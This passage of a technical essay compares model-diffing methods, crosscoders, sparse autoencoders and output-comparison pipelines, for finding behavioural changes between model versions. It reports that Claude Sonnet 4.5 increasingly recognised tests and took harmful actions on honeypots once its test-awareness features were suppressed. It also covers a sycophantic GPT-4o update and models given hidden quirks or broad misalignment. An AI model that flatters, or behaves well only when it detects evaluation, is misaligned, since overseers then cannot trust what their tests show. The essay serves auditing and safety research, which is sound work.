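The same seed control would work for crosscoders. A researcher could train two dense models from different seeds and one MoE, all on the same data, then run the same crosscoder on the two dense models and on one dense model and the MoE. If the dense pair also produced thousands of exclusive features, the architecture would explain little of the difference that Chaudhari and colleagues found. However, only small models are cheap enough to train repeatedly, and a diff of five-layer models trained on papers, code and stories would not find behaviors such as copyright refusals or political bias.

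## Comparing successive releases of one model line

OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the usual example of why to compare each new release with the one before it. Dumas and colleagues open their post by asking whether model diffing could have caught it, and Anthropic describes monitoring updates as a particularly useful application of the DFC. The claim that a diff would have caught the problem is hypothetical, as Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge. Testing it would require the weights of both versions, which only OpenAI is known to have.

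The change in GPT-4o might well not have shown up in a list of features exclusive to one version. The old version surely had a concept of flattery, since researchers can extract a sycophancy direction even from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The update presumably made the model use that concept more strongly or more often. Suppose the flattery feature's decoder vector had length 1.0 in the old version and 1.3 in the new one. Its relative decoder norm would be 1.3 / 2.3 ≈ 0.57, so it would count as shared even under a loose cut-off of 0.625. If the new version flattered people more often but no more strongly, the decoder vectors might not change, and the difference might appear only in text the new version had written.

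A reviewer looking for changes of degree therefore has to examine the shared features too. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* uses the relative norm and the angle between the two decoder vectors to sort shared features into those that fine-tuning preserved, amplified, weakened or redirected. It compares six methods of training on human preferences, each applied to three small models. Some methods mostly preserved the geometry of the shared features, while one rotated these features and another weakened them. The same method could also affect model families differently, so a reviewer can't assume that every update changes features in the same way.

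### What developers have compared

The best-documented use on a commercial model is in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which Jiralerspong and Bricken cite as a success for model diffing. The tool was a single sparse autoencoder, not a crosscoder, and it compared two stages of the same training run:

1. Anthropic trained the SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot from post-training, the fine-tuning stage.
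2. It checked that the SAE also worked on other snapshots, with stable reconstruction error and sparsity.
3. It ran an early snapshot and the final model on the same sets of text. Several of these were honeypots, invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave.
4. It averaged each feature's activation over all tokens and ranked the features by how much they had changed.

Several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that had increased most. The table gives their ranks, with a dash for features outside the top ten:

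| Feature | Synthetic honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content | – | 7 | – | – |

The model seems to have become better at recognizing tests. For the synthetic honeypots, Anthropic took measurements only on the prompts, so the model's remarks about being tested can't explain the increase. The researchers then suppressed these four features and ten other directions related to fiction or testing. The unsteered model took no harmful action on 100 honeypots, but suppressing some of the directions raised the rate of harmful actions to as high as 8% or 9%. Suppressing ten random features produced no harmful actions. The effect was absent on some other tests, but the random control makes this better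 causal evidence than most steering results.

The researchers already had reason to look for test awareness, because over 80% of the final model's honeypot responses included a statement that it was being tested. The results also depended heavily on the choice of text. There was almost no change on ordinary pretraining documents, and on random chat questions the largest changes mostly concerned conversation formatting.

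On a set of sycophancy tests, features for factual explanation became more active over the same period that Claude became less sycophantic. When Anthropic repeated the analysis for Claude Opus 4.5, a feature for expressing appreciation and empathy was among those whose activity fell most on sycophancy prompts. The same measurement might have detected the opposite change in GPT-4o. But these results came from prompts chosen to test sycophancy, so researchers already knew to look for it.

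To compare two releases, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used a method that reads only outputs. Logit diff amplification takes the scores (logits) that each model gives to every possible next token and exaggerates the difference:

amplified = new + α(new − old)

Setting α to 0 gives the new model, and setting it to −1 gives the old one. At α = 1, the model mentioned more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it was being tested, and it often did so sooner. It was also blunter, and sometimes offered "a reality check" in response to a factual mistake.

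Anthropic reports how behavioral metrics changed from Sonnet 4.6 to a later release, Claude Sonnet 5. Sycophancy fell markedly, while overly discouraging "wet blanket" responses became slightly more common. No crosscoder comparison of two full generations seems to be public, although developers may have run one privately. In March 2026, Anthropic said it had not yet applied the DFC to frontier models.

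### Small changes and mirror features

Two close versions of a model should be easier to compare than Llama and Qwen because their directions mostly match, but this similarity also creates problems for a crosscoder.

A small change between releases could determine whether a model gives dangerous advice, but it has very little effect on a crosscoder's training loss. Suppose that each version's activations have a squared length of 100, and that an update adds a vector of length 1 on 1% of tokens. Missing this change completely adds only 1² × 0.01 = 0.01 to the crosscoder's average squared error. If the crosscoder explains 82% of the variance, as those for Llama and Qwen did, its total error for the two versions is about 36. Learning the change would reduce that error by about one part in 3,600, so using the feature for almost any common concept that the dictionary still lacks would reduce it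 more.

The other problem is mirror features, which are labeled "exclusive" to one model but match "exclusive" features in the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that these features can make their method work poorly for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, and they leave the cause to future work.

The DFC's reserved features may be part of the cause. When the shared part has no room for a concept, the A-only and B-only parts can both learn it. If the models are two close versions, nearly everything the shared part leaves out is common to both models.

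A reviewer comparing close versions can look for an A-only and a B-only feature whose decoder vectors point in nearly the same direction, a check that isn't available for unrelated models. If the two features also fire on the same tokens, they almost certainly represent one shared concept, and the reviewer can discard the pair. If they fire on different tokens, the update may have changed where the model uses the concept, which is a real difference that tied crosscoders can represent.

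### Training on the difference

*Delta-Crosscoder*, from March 2026, addresses the problem of small changes by adding the difference between the two models' activations to the training loss. If A is the old version and B is the new one, the extra term is

‖(xᴮ − xᴬ) − Σ fᵢ(dᵢᴮ − dᵢᴬ)‖²

where the sum covers only the non-shared features. A concept that contributes the same vector to both activations cancels in xᴮ − xᴬ, however common it is. In the earlier example, the difference would be zero on 99% of tokens and would consist entirely of the update's effect on the rest. The shared features still help to reconstruct each model, but they can't be used to explain the difference.

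The method reserves 20% of the dictionary for shared features, while Jiralerspong and Bricken's main DFC reserved 90%. The few shared features may be active more often, much as in the design with designated shared features.

The training text also differs from that of an ordinary crosscoder because it includes replies from the two models being compared. The researchers generate replies to 200,000 general prompts, half with the old version and half with the new, and run both models on all of the resulting text. This text makes up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. Including the new version's own replies should help with a change like the one in GPT-4o.

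The researchers tested the method on ten "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a known quirk through narrow fine-tuning. Some stated false facts as true, some gave hints about a secret word without revealing it, and some had become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow set of bad examples. For each model organism, they took the three non-shared features with the highest relative norm for the fine-tuned model. They steered both versions of the model with these features and inspected the text that most activated each feature. In one misaligned model, the strongest feature activated on sexualized role-play, manipulative persuasion and risky investments.

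*Delta-Crosscoder* reports that its method found features that caused the planted behavior in every setting, while earlier crosscoders found none with a comparable effect. The method used dictionaries of only about 17,000 to 20,000 features and explained nearly as much variance as a standard crosscoder. It also outperformed methods based on SAEs and matched the Activation Difference Lens, which studies activation differences without a dictionary. Someone who only wants to know what a narrow fine-tune did could therefore use the simpler Activation Difference Lens.

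These results are encouraging for small, targeted updates but less informative about a normal release, which may change hundreds of behaviors at once. Each model organism has one main quirk, and the researchers knew what it was when they judged the features. In a real release, the three most extreme features might all concern formatting or a new writing style, while a dangerous change ranks much lower. The researchers also included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training text by default, although leaving it out didn't change the results qualitatively. A developer comparing its own releases would have that data, but an outside auditor usually wouldn't.

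### A model trained to use tools

In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) tested the DFC on a larger change in behavior. They compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to call external tools, such as a search function, in a fixed format. Half of the crosscoders' training examples were general web text and half were tool use.

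They trained 48 crosscoders, 36 of them DFCs and 12 standard ones. The dictionaries had 8,192 or 16,384 features, with a limit of 45, 90 or 160 active at once. Each DFC reserved 3%, 5% or 10% of its dictionary for each model, with or without an extra penalty on the exclusive features. Training was short, at about 9 million activation pairs per crosscoder, whereas Jiralerspong and Bricken used a training set of 100 million pairs for Llama and Qwen.

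First, Shportko and colleagues replaced each model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction and checked whether the model named a suitable tool:

| Model | Before | After, average of 48 crosscoders |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to use tools | 19% | 50.1% |
| Base | 0% | 6.8% |

The tool-trained model did much better at its task when it used the crosscoders' imperfect reconstructions of the activations. Shportko and colleagues suggest that the sparsity limit removes noise and keeps what matters for choosing a tool. Alternatively, the crosscoders' training text, half of which is tool use, may bias their reconstructions towards tool use in general.

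The paper calls the base model's gain "capability spillover". A crosscoder normally computes its code from both models' activations, so some of this gain may come directly from the tool-trained model's activations through the shared features. The base model never produced the required format with any of the 48 crosscoders.

The DFCs didn't outperform the standard crosscoders in this test. The tool-trained model gained 30.5 percentage points with DFCs and 32.9 with standard crosscoders. The base model gained 6.1 and 8.9 points, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The penalty on exclusive features also reduced the tool-trained model's gain from 34.8 to 25.8 points when 5% of the dictionary was reserved for each model. Shportko and colleagues conclude that the exclusive part concentrates the strongest signs of tool use but doesn't contain the whole ability.

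Steering gave the result in the paper's title. Shportko and colleagues amplified selected features in the tool-trained model and measured the gain on 40 prompts:

| Features amplified | Number | Gain in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFC, exclusive to the tool-trained model | 1 | 65.0 | 47.9 to 82.1 |
| DFC, shared | 38 | 62.5 | 43.8 to 81.2 |
| Standard crosscoder | 2 | 57.5 | 41.5 to 73.5 |
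| Standard crosscoder | 33 | 70.0 | 53.5 to 86.5 |

Shportko and colleagues exaggerate the gap between the two designs when they present the DFC's main advantage as one feature achieving about as much as 33 from the standard crosscoder. Just two features from the standard crosscoder gained 57.5 points, well within the margin of error, and the two designs were equal when averaged over all matched settings. Each row also gives the best result from a range of steering strengths, which favors settings that did well by chance when there are only 40 prompts.

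Amplifying features exclusive to the base model had no effect on the tool-trained model. Shportko and colleagues rightly treat this only as a check on their code, since a DFC sets those features' decoder vectors for the tool-trained model to zero.

The study shows that a DFC can capture a change between two closely related models, despite Jiralerspong and Bricken's trouble with mirror features. *Delta-Crosscoder* reports that DFCs fail after narrow fine-tuning. The two results are compatible because tool use is a large change and half of the training examples showed it, whereas a planted false belief affects few tokens. Shportko and colleagues also picked features by how differently they fired on tool-use and general text, which required knowing what had changed. Their study therefore shows how well a DFC can isolate a known difference, but an auditor also needs to find unknown ones.

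### More than two versions

A developer may want to follow a feature through a whole series of updates. A crosscoder extends to this case without any new machinery. With N versions, each version v has its own encoder and decoder, and all of them use the same feature activations:

x⁽ᵛ⁾ ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ⁽ᵛ⁾ + c⁽ᵛ⁾, for v = 1, 2, …, N

The lengths of a feature's N decoder vectors then form a history:

| Feature (invented) | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
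|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Refusing medical questions | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Calling tools | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Flattery | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The date feature is stable across versions, the refusal feature gradually fades, and the tool-use feature first appears in version 3. The flattery feature rises in version 3 and falls again in version 4, roughly as one might expect if a developer had released a sycophantic update and then corrected it. Comparing only two neighboring versions would show the slow loss of the refusal feature less clearly.

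In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) apply crosscoders to continual learning, where a network learns several tasks in turn and often forgets the earlier ones. They trace features in a vision model as it learns in stages from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labeled photographs. Their theory attributes forgetting to scaling, which changes the length of a feature's vector, and rotation, which changes its direction.

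Length alone can be misleading, because features also interfere with one another. Masip and colleagues use a measure of how much of a layer's capacity a feature has to itself:

Cᵢ = (φᵢ · φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ · φⱼ)²

Here φᵢ is the vector of feature i, and the sum runs over all features, including i. Suppose a layer has two features of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.5. Each has a capacity of 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. If an update doubles the length of the second feature, the capacity of the first falls to 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. The first feature's own history would stay flat at 1.0, even though the feature would now be harder for the rest of the network to read.

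Rotation can also cause forgetting, even when the decoder vector's length stays the same. Later layers read a feature along a particular direction, so they receive a weaker signal if the feature turns away from it. Masip and colleagues note that adjusting the later layers can restore the lost performance when the feature's capacity is intact. A history should therefore include both the length of each version's decoder vector and its angle to the previous version's vector.

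In their simplified mathematical model, a feature that a new task never uses stays unchanged unless weight decay (a training rule that shrinks weights) makes it fade. The features most at risk are those that the new task activates but needs for a conflicting purpose. If this holds for language models, the features to check after an update are old ones that the new training data also activates, such as refusal features when a developer trains a model to be more helpful. Results from a vision model trained on small photographs are weak evidence about language models, but the prediction is specific enough to test.

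A crosscoder's bias towards shared features gets worse as more versions are compared. A feature present in five versions reduces five reconstruction errors, while one that first appears in the newest version reduces only one. Yet a reviewer of the newest version most needs to see the new feature. Reserving parts of the dictionary for particular combinations of versions could help, but the number of parts grows quickly. A DFC needs three parts for two versions and would need 2⁵ − 1 = 31 to cover every combination of five, or 15 if each feature can appear and disappear only once. Comparing each update separately would avoid this, but would require matching features across the resulting dictionaries.

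### When the tokenizer or the weights start afresh

Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that new releases often have new architectures, so a method for comparing releases in a model line has to handle more than small updates. Changing the tokenizer and training from new random weights cause separate problems.

If a new release changes the tokenizer, its activations no longer match the previous release's by position, so a crosscoder needs the tokens aligned first. Logit diff amplification also stops working in its simple form, because the two models no longer share a vocabulary. Even if the tokenizer stays the same, a new chat template may change some features only because the markers around each message are different.

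A release trained from scratch doesn't share a common set of directions with its predecessor, so comparing the two is as hard as comparing unrelated models. An SAE trained on the old model generally won't work on the new one. The check for mirror features and the history of rotations also fail, because they depend on angles between the two releases' decoder vectors. The lengths of those vectors can still be compared after rescaling.

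| Method | Continued training, new tokenizer | New weights, same tokenizer | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE for all versions | Probably works | Fails | Fails |
| Loss on the activation difference | Needs token alignment | Fails | Fails |
| Crosscoder or DFC | Needs token alignment | Works | Needs token alignment |
| Logit diff amplification | Fails | Works | Fails |

An outside auditor with access to the weights may not know whether a developer continued training an old model or started again. The auditor can investigate this with the check that Anthropic ran on its SAE. If an SAE trained on the old release reconstructs the new release's activations about as well as the old release's, with about as many active features, the old directions have probably survived, which suggests that the developer continued training the old model.

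Even then, the old dictionary may not describe the changes well. Dumas and colleagues report that OpenAI detected emergent misalignment by looking for base-model SAE features that became more active after fine-tuning. When they tried a similar approach on Gemma 2 2B, the features it identified as chat-specific weren't interpretable. They suggest that the template tokens may have interfered, their SAE may have been too small or undertrained, or chat training may have changed the model too much.

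## Crosscoders against methods that compare outputs

A reviewer can compare two models without reading their activations by giving both the same prompts and asking a third language model to describe how their answers differ. This method doesn't require aligning tokens or matching layers, and it works on closed models. Like a crosscoder, it can also find differences that nobody thought to test for, and Anthropic's main argument for diffing is that it can find such differences. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared the DFC only with other crosscoders, so their results can't show whether it finds anything that this simpler method would miss.

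### From answers to hypotheses

In *VibeCheck* (2024), an early method of this kind, a language model proposes differences between two models' answers, and further tests check whether each difference predicts which model wrote an answer. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, built an improved version:

1. Collect one answer from each model to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations.
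2. For each prompt, ask Gemini 2.5 Flash to list the differences between the two answers.
3. Replace the models' names with a placeholder and group similar descriptions, so that "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" end up together.
4. Ask Gemini to summarize each group as one testable hypothesis.
5. Assign the hypothesis to the model that most descriptions in the group name, and drop the group if that majority is below 65%.

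A judge model then checks each hypothesis on 500 new prompts, without knowing which model it's about. This gives two scores:

frequency = prompts where the behavior appears / all prompts

accuracy = prompts where the judge picks the predicted model / prompts where the behavior appears

Earlier work used a single score, equivalent to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A behavior that appears on 10% of prompts and always comes from the predicted model scores 0.1. A behavior that appears on every prompt but comes from the predicted model only 55% of the time also scores 0.1. A safety reviewer would care much more about the first, so reporting frequency and accuracy separately makes sense.

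### Language models against sparse dictionaries

Kempf and colleagues compared this method with one that uses an SAE, but both methods work only from the models' outputs. The SAE method comes from Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025). *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* describes feeding each answer to a third "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B. The SAE isn't a crosscoder, and it uses the reader's activations rather than those of the models being compared. Its 65,536 features label what each answer contains, and the features whose frequency differs most between the two sets of answers become hypotheses about how the models differ.

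| Pair | Language-model method | SAE reader |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B and a copy trained on risky financial advice | Found the harmful advice | Found the harmful advice |
| Gemma 2 9B and a copy trained to assume that the user is a woman | Missed the assumption | Missed the assumption |
| Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Found more tables in the newer one | Found more tables and mathematical notation |

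The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency overall. The language-model method gave more general descriptions, such as using tables to organize information, while the SAE reader pointed to pipe and hyphen characters. Only the language-model method detected that the fine-tuned Qwen wrote much shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. Its hypothesis about harmful advice had a frequency of 3.4% (17 of the 500 test prompts), and the judge picked the right model on all 17.

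Jiang and colleagues had reported a clearer advantage for the SAE reader, which found larger differences in frequency at a half to an eighth of the cost. But they used a weaker language-model baseline and a score that doesn't separate frequency from accuracy, so the later result is probably the better guide to how these methods compare on closely related models.

None of the pairs that Kempf and colleagues tested had different architectures. Jiang and colleagues did compare models from different developers, testing Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro each against nine other frontier models. They found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions at least 20 percentage points more often than any of the nine. Output comparison can therefore find specific, checkable differences between unrelated models, but we can't tell how many it missed, because nobody knows the full list of differences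 between Grok-4 and its rivals. No published head-to-head comparison of these methods includes a crosscoder.

### Surprises without internals

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) added stricter statistics. Its pipeline writes one hypothesis for each group of related prompts, based on about 20 pairs of answers. A second language model then scores how well new answers fit the hypothesis, without labels showing which model wrote them. The pipeline keeps a hypothesis only if these scores distinguish the two models after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

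Thirty-six personas were planted in Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one at a time, by adding an instruction to its prompt. The pipeline recovered the persona in every run, even without the prompts written to test that persona. This was a fairly easy test, since an instruction to play a character affects almost every answer.

In a more interesting experiment, they changed ten facts in a Llama 3 8B model by altering its weights directly. The edited model drifted towards Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union in unrelated answers, and often described entertainers as political figures. One of the edits concerned Tirana, the Albanian capital, so the drift was probably a side effect. A standard benchmark based on yes-or-no answers showed almost no change. A diff should find unexpected differences like this drift, and the pipeline found it without access to activations.

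The differences the pipeline finds depend on its prompts, though. When Pope and colleagues compared a Llama 2 7B model with a version trained to forget Harry Potter, prompts about values and personality produced no confirmed differences, while prompts asking for facts about people and other subjects produced about ten.

### Censorship was already visible

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, found the best-known kind of difference in the crosscoder diffs from behavior alone. Their method searches for topics that a model refuses to discuss:

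1. Ask about "a sensitive topic" and write the first words of the model's answer or reasoning for it, so that it continues with a list of forbidden topics.
2. Keep up to ten new terms from the list.
3. Have the model write six requests about each term, then answer them without the forced opening. If it refuses in at least half of the cases, count the term as forbidden.
4. Use a forbidden term as the starting point for the next round.

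The first test of this method used Tulu-3-8B, an open model whose developers published its safety training data. According to the abstract, the method found 31 of 36 known topics within 1,000 prompts, although the breakdown by category adds up to 30. Simply asking the model for a list found 28.

The forced opening mattered more for DeepSeek-R1-70B, a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained further. There the method found refusals on Taiwan, human rights, protests and other subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party that simply asking the model had not revealed. The original Llama-3.3-70B did not refuse these subjects. The two models behaved much more alike on illegal activities, so a reviewer comparing their lists of forbidden topics would have readily noticed the difference on Chinese politics.

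*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on nearly all of the 99 topics examined, DeepSeek-R1's visible reasoning contained more words relevant to the question than its final answer did. A reader could therefore see that the model left things out by comparing the two.

These studies didn't examine Qwen3-8B or the smaller DeepSeek model used in the crosscoder diffs. But Jiralerspong and Bricken cite Rager and colleagues as the reason they expected ideological features to appear. The broad difference was already known, and the crosscoder added a direction that controls the behavior.

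Rager and colleagues also found a difference that a developer had missed. Perplexity had trained a version of DeepSeek-R1-70B to remove its censorship, and its own fixed tests suggested that this had worked. The full-precision model answered the sensitive questions, but an 8-bit version, which stores the weights less precisely to save computing, refused ten groups of topics that the full-precision model accepted. Perplexity was using the 8-bit version in its public service and later fixed the problem.

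This search detects only refusals, so it would miss a model that answers every question with propaganda. It also requires control over the start of the model's answer, which most commercial interfaces don't allow.

### What activations could add

Steering is the clearest advantage of working with internals. Output comparison can establish that Qwen defends the government, but it doesn't provide a direction in the activations that a reviewer could suppress. Once output comparison has identified the behavior, however, the reviewer can extract a persona vector for it without a crosscoder. Steering is therefore a reason for having access to activations in general, more than for using crosscoders.

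The more important claim is that activations can reveal a tendency that no test prompt elicits. There are good reasons to expect this. If one prompt in 2,000 triggers a behavior, a set of 1,000 random prompts has about a 61% chance of missing it. The crosscoder for Llama and Qwen was trained on 100 million pairs of activations. If each text yielded 500 pairs, that would be 200,000 texts, and about 100 of them would touch on a subject that appears in one text in 2,000. The model also only has to read about the subject, without showing the behavior in an answer.

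Kempf and colleagues confirmed that the fine-tuned Gemma model assumes a female user when somebody asks what to wear to a wedding. But only 57 of their 1,000 prompts seemed likely to bring out this assumption, and even on those, the original and fine-tuned models assumed a female user about equally often, in under 7% of answers. A larger set of 513 suitable prompts gave the same result. If the fine-tuned model represents the user as a woman throughout a conversation, a crosscoder might detect this even when the model's answers don't show it.

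Kempf and colleagues say that access to internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption, but they didn't test this. A crosscoder could also miss it if the model stores its guess about the user mainly at the control tokens between messages, because the alignment method that Jiralerspong and Bricken use would discard those activations.

The best experimental evidence that comparing outputs can miss harmful behavior comes from Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which brought out harmful actions that did not appear in the model's ordinary answers to the same prompts. However, that work used an SAE on versions of one model, and the researchers already had a reason to look.

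No published case yet shows a crosscoder finding a tendency in unrelated models that a serious output comparison had missed. The closest is the unexpected copyright refusal feature in GPT-OSS. The crosscoder could learn this feature only because such refusals appear in the training text, half of which is real chats. If a reviewer had given both models those chats as prompts, comparing their outputs would probably have revealed the difference too.

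### What each method costs

Labeling a DFC's features with Claude 4.1 Opus is a larger burden than collecting activations and training the DFC. The language-model method that Kempf and colleagues used needs far fewer queries than this labeling. It uses 1,000 queries to list differences and about 40 to summarize them. The judge can check up to ten hypotheses at a time, so checking 40 hypotheses on all 1,500 prompts takes another 6,000 queries.

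| | DFC | Language-model comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 100 million activation pairs | 3,000 answers, at most 3.1 million tokens |
| Processor time | 96 hours on H100s | Time to generate the answers |
| Language-model queries | About 500,000 | About 7,000 |
| Items to review | About 13,100 exclusive features | About 40 hypotheses |

Output comparison thus needs about a seventieth as many queries, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is smaller and cheaper than Claude 4.1 Opus. Pope and colleagues' pipeline costs about $0.09 per hypothesis generated and tested. At that rate, all 200 hypotheses from their three sets of prompts would cost about $18.

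Labeling only the crosscoder's exclusive features would take about 50,000 queries and cut the cost gap from seventyfold to sevenfold. Even the full cost is trivial for a developer about to release a major model, and the reviewer's time matters more. Claude's filter still left 602 flagged features for Llama and Qwen, each of which might need its own prompts and steering tests. The 40 hypotheses from comparing outputs already come with a measured accuracy and frequency.

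The gap also widens as the number of models grows. Training a separate crosscoder for each pair of ten models would take 45 runs, but a reviewer could collect each model's answers once and reuse them in every comparison.

The two methods could also work together. A reviewer can use a crosscoder's exclusive features to find subjects, such as Hong Kong or song lyrics, and then ask both models about them. The crosscoder would help with choosing prompts, which is the weakest part of output comparison, and the reviewer would judge the models by their actual behavior.

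### A planted difference between unrelated models

To decide whether a crosscoder is worth the extra effort, researchers would have to plant a known difference between unrelated models and have both methods search for it blind. Existing tests meet only some of these conditions. Pope and colleagues planted personas, and Kempf and colleagues used models with known quirks, but both studies compared closely related models and neither tested a crosscoder.

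An organizer could fine-tune many copies of Qwen, giving most of them a different quirk and a few none. Some quirks should appear on one ordinary prompt in 30, others on one in 2,000, and some only after an unusual phrase. One team would train a DFC on Llama and each altered Qwen, and the other would see only the models' answers. Both teams would have the same budget and submit ten ranked hypotheses for each pair of models. Judges who don't know which team wrote a list would check it for the planted quirk.

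Three details would determine whether this test works. The teams must not compare the altered copy with the public version of Qwen, because comparing a model with its fine-tuned version is an easier task. The organizer should mix the quirk's training data with ordinary data, since narrow fine-tuning can leave unusually obvious traces. And because Llama and Qwen already differ in many ways, the judges should count a hypothesis as a success only if it describes the quirk specifically and doesn't also appear in the lists for unaltered copies.

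The test would need a fair number of models. Suppose that in 20 trials the crosscoder alone found eight quirks, output comparison alone found two, and both or neither found the rest. If the methods were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 11% of the time. If both counts doubled over 40 trials, that chance would fall to about 1%. The crosscoder team could reuse Llama's activations throughout but would still have to train and label 40 dictionaries.

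The results for rare quirks would matter most. If the crosscoder found quirks that ordinary prompts almost never trigger, it would be worth the effort even if it did worse on common ones. If comparing outputs worked as well on the rare quirks, a reviewer should start with outputs and use activations only to explain any differences found.
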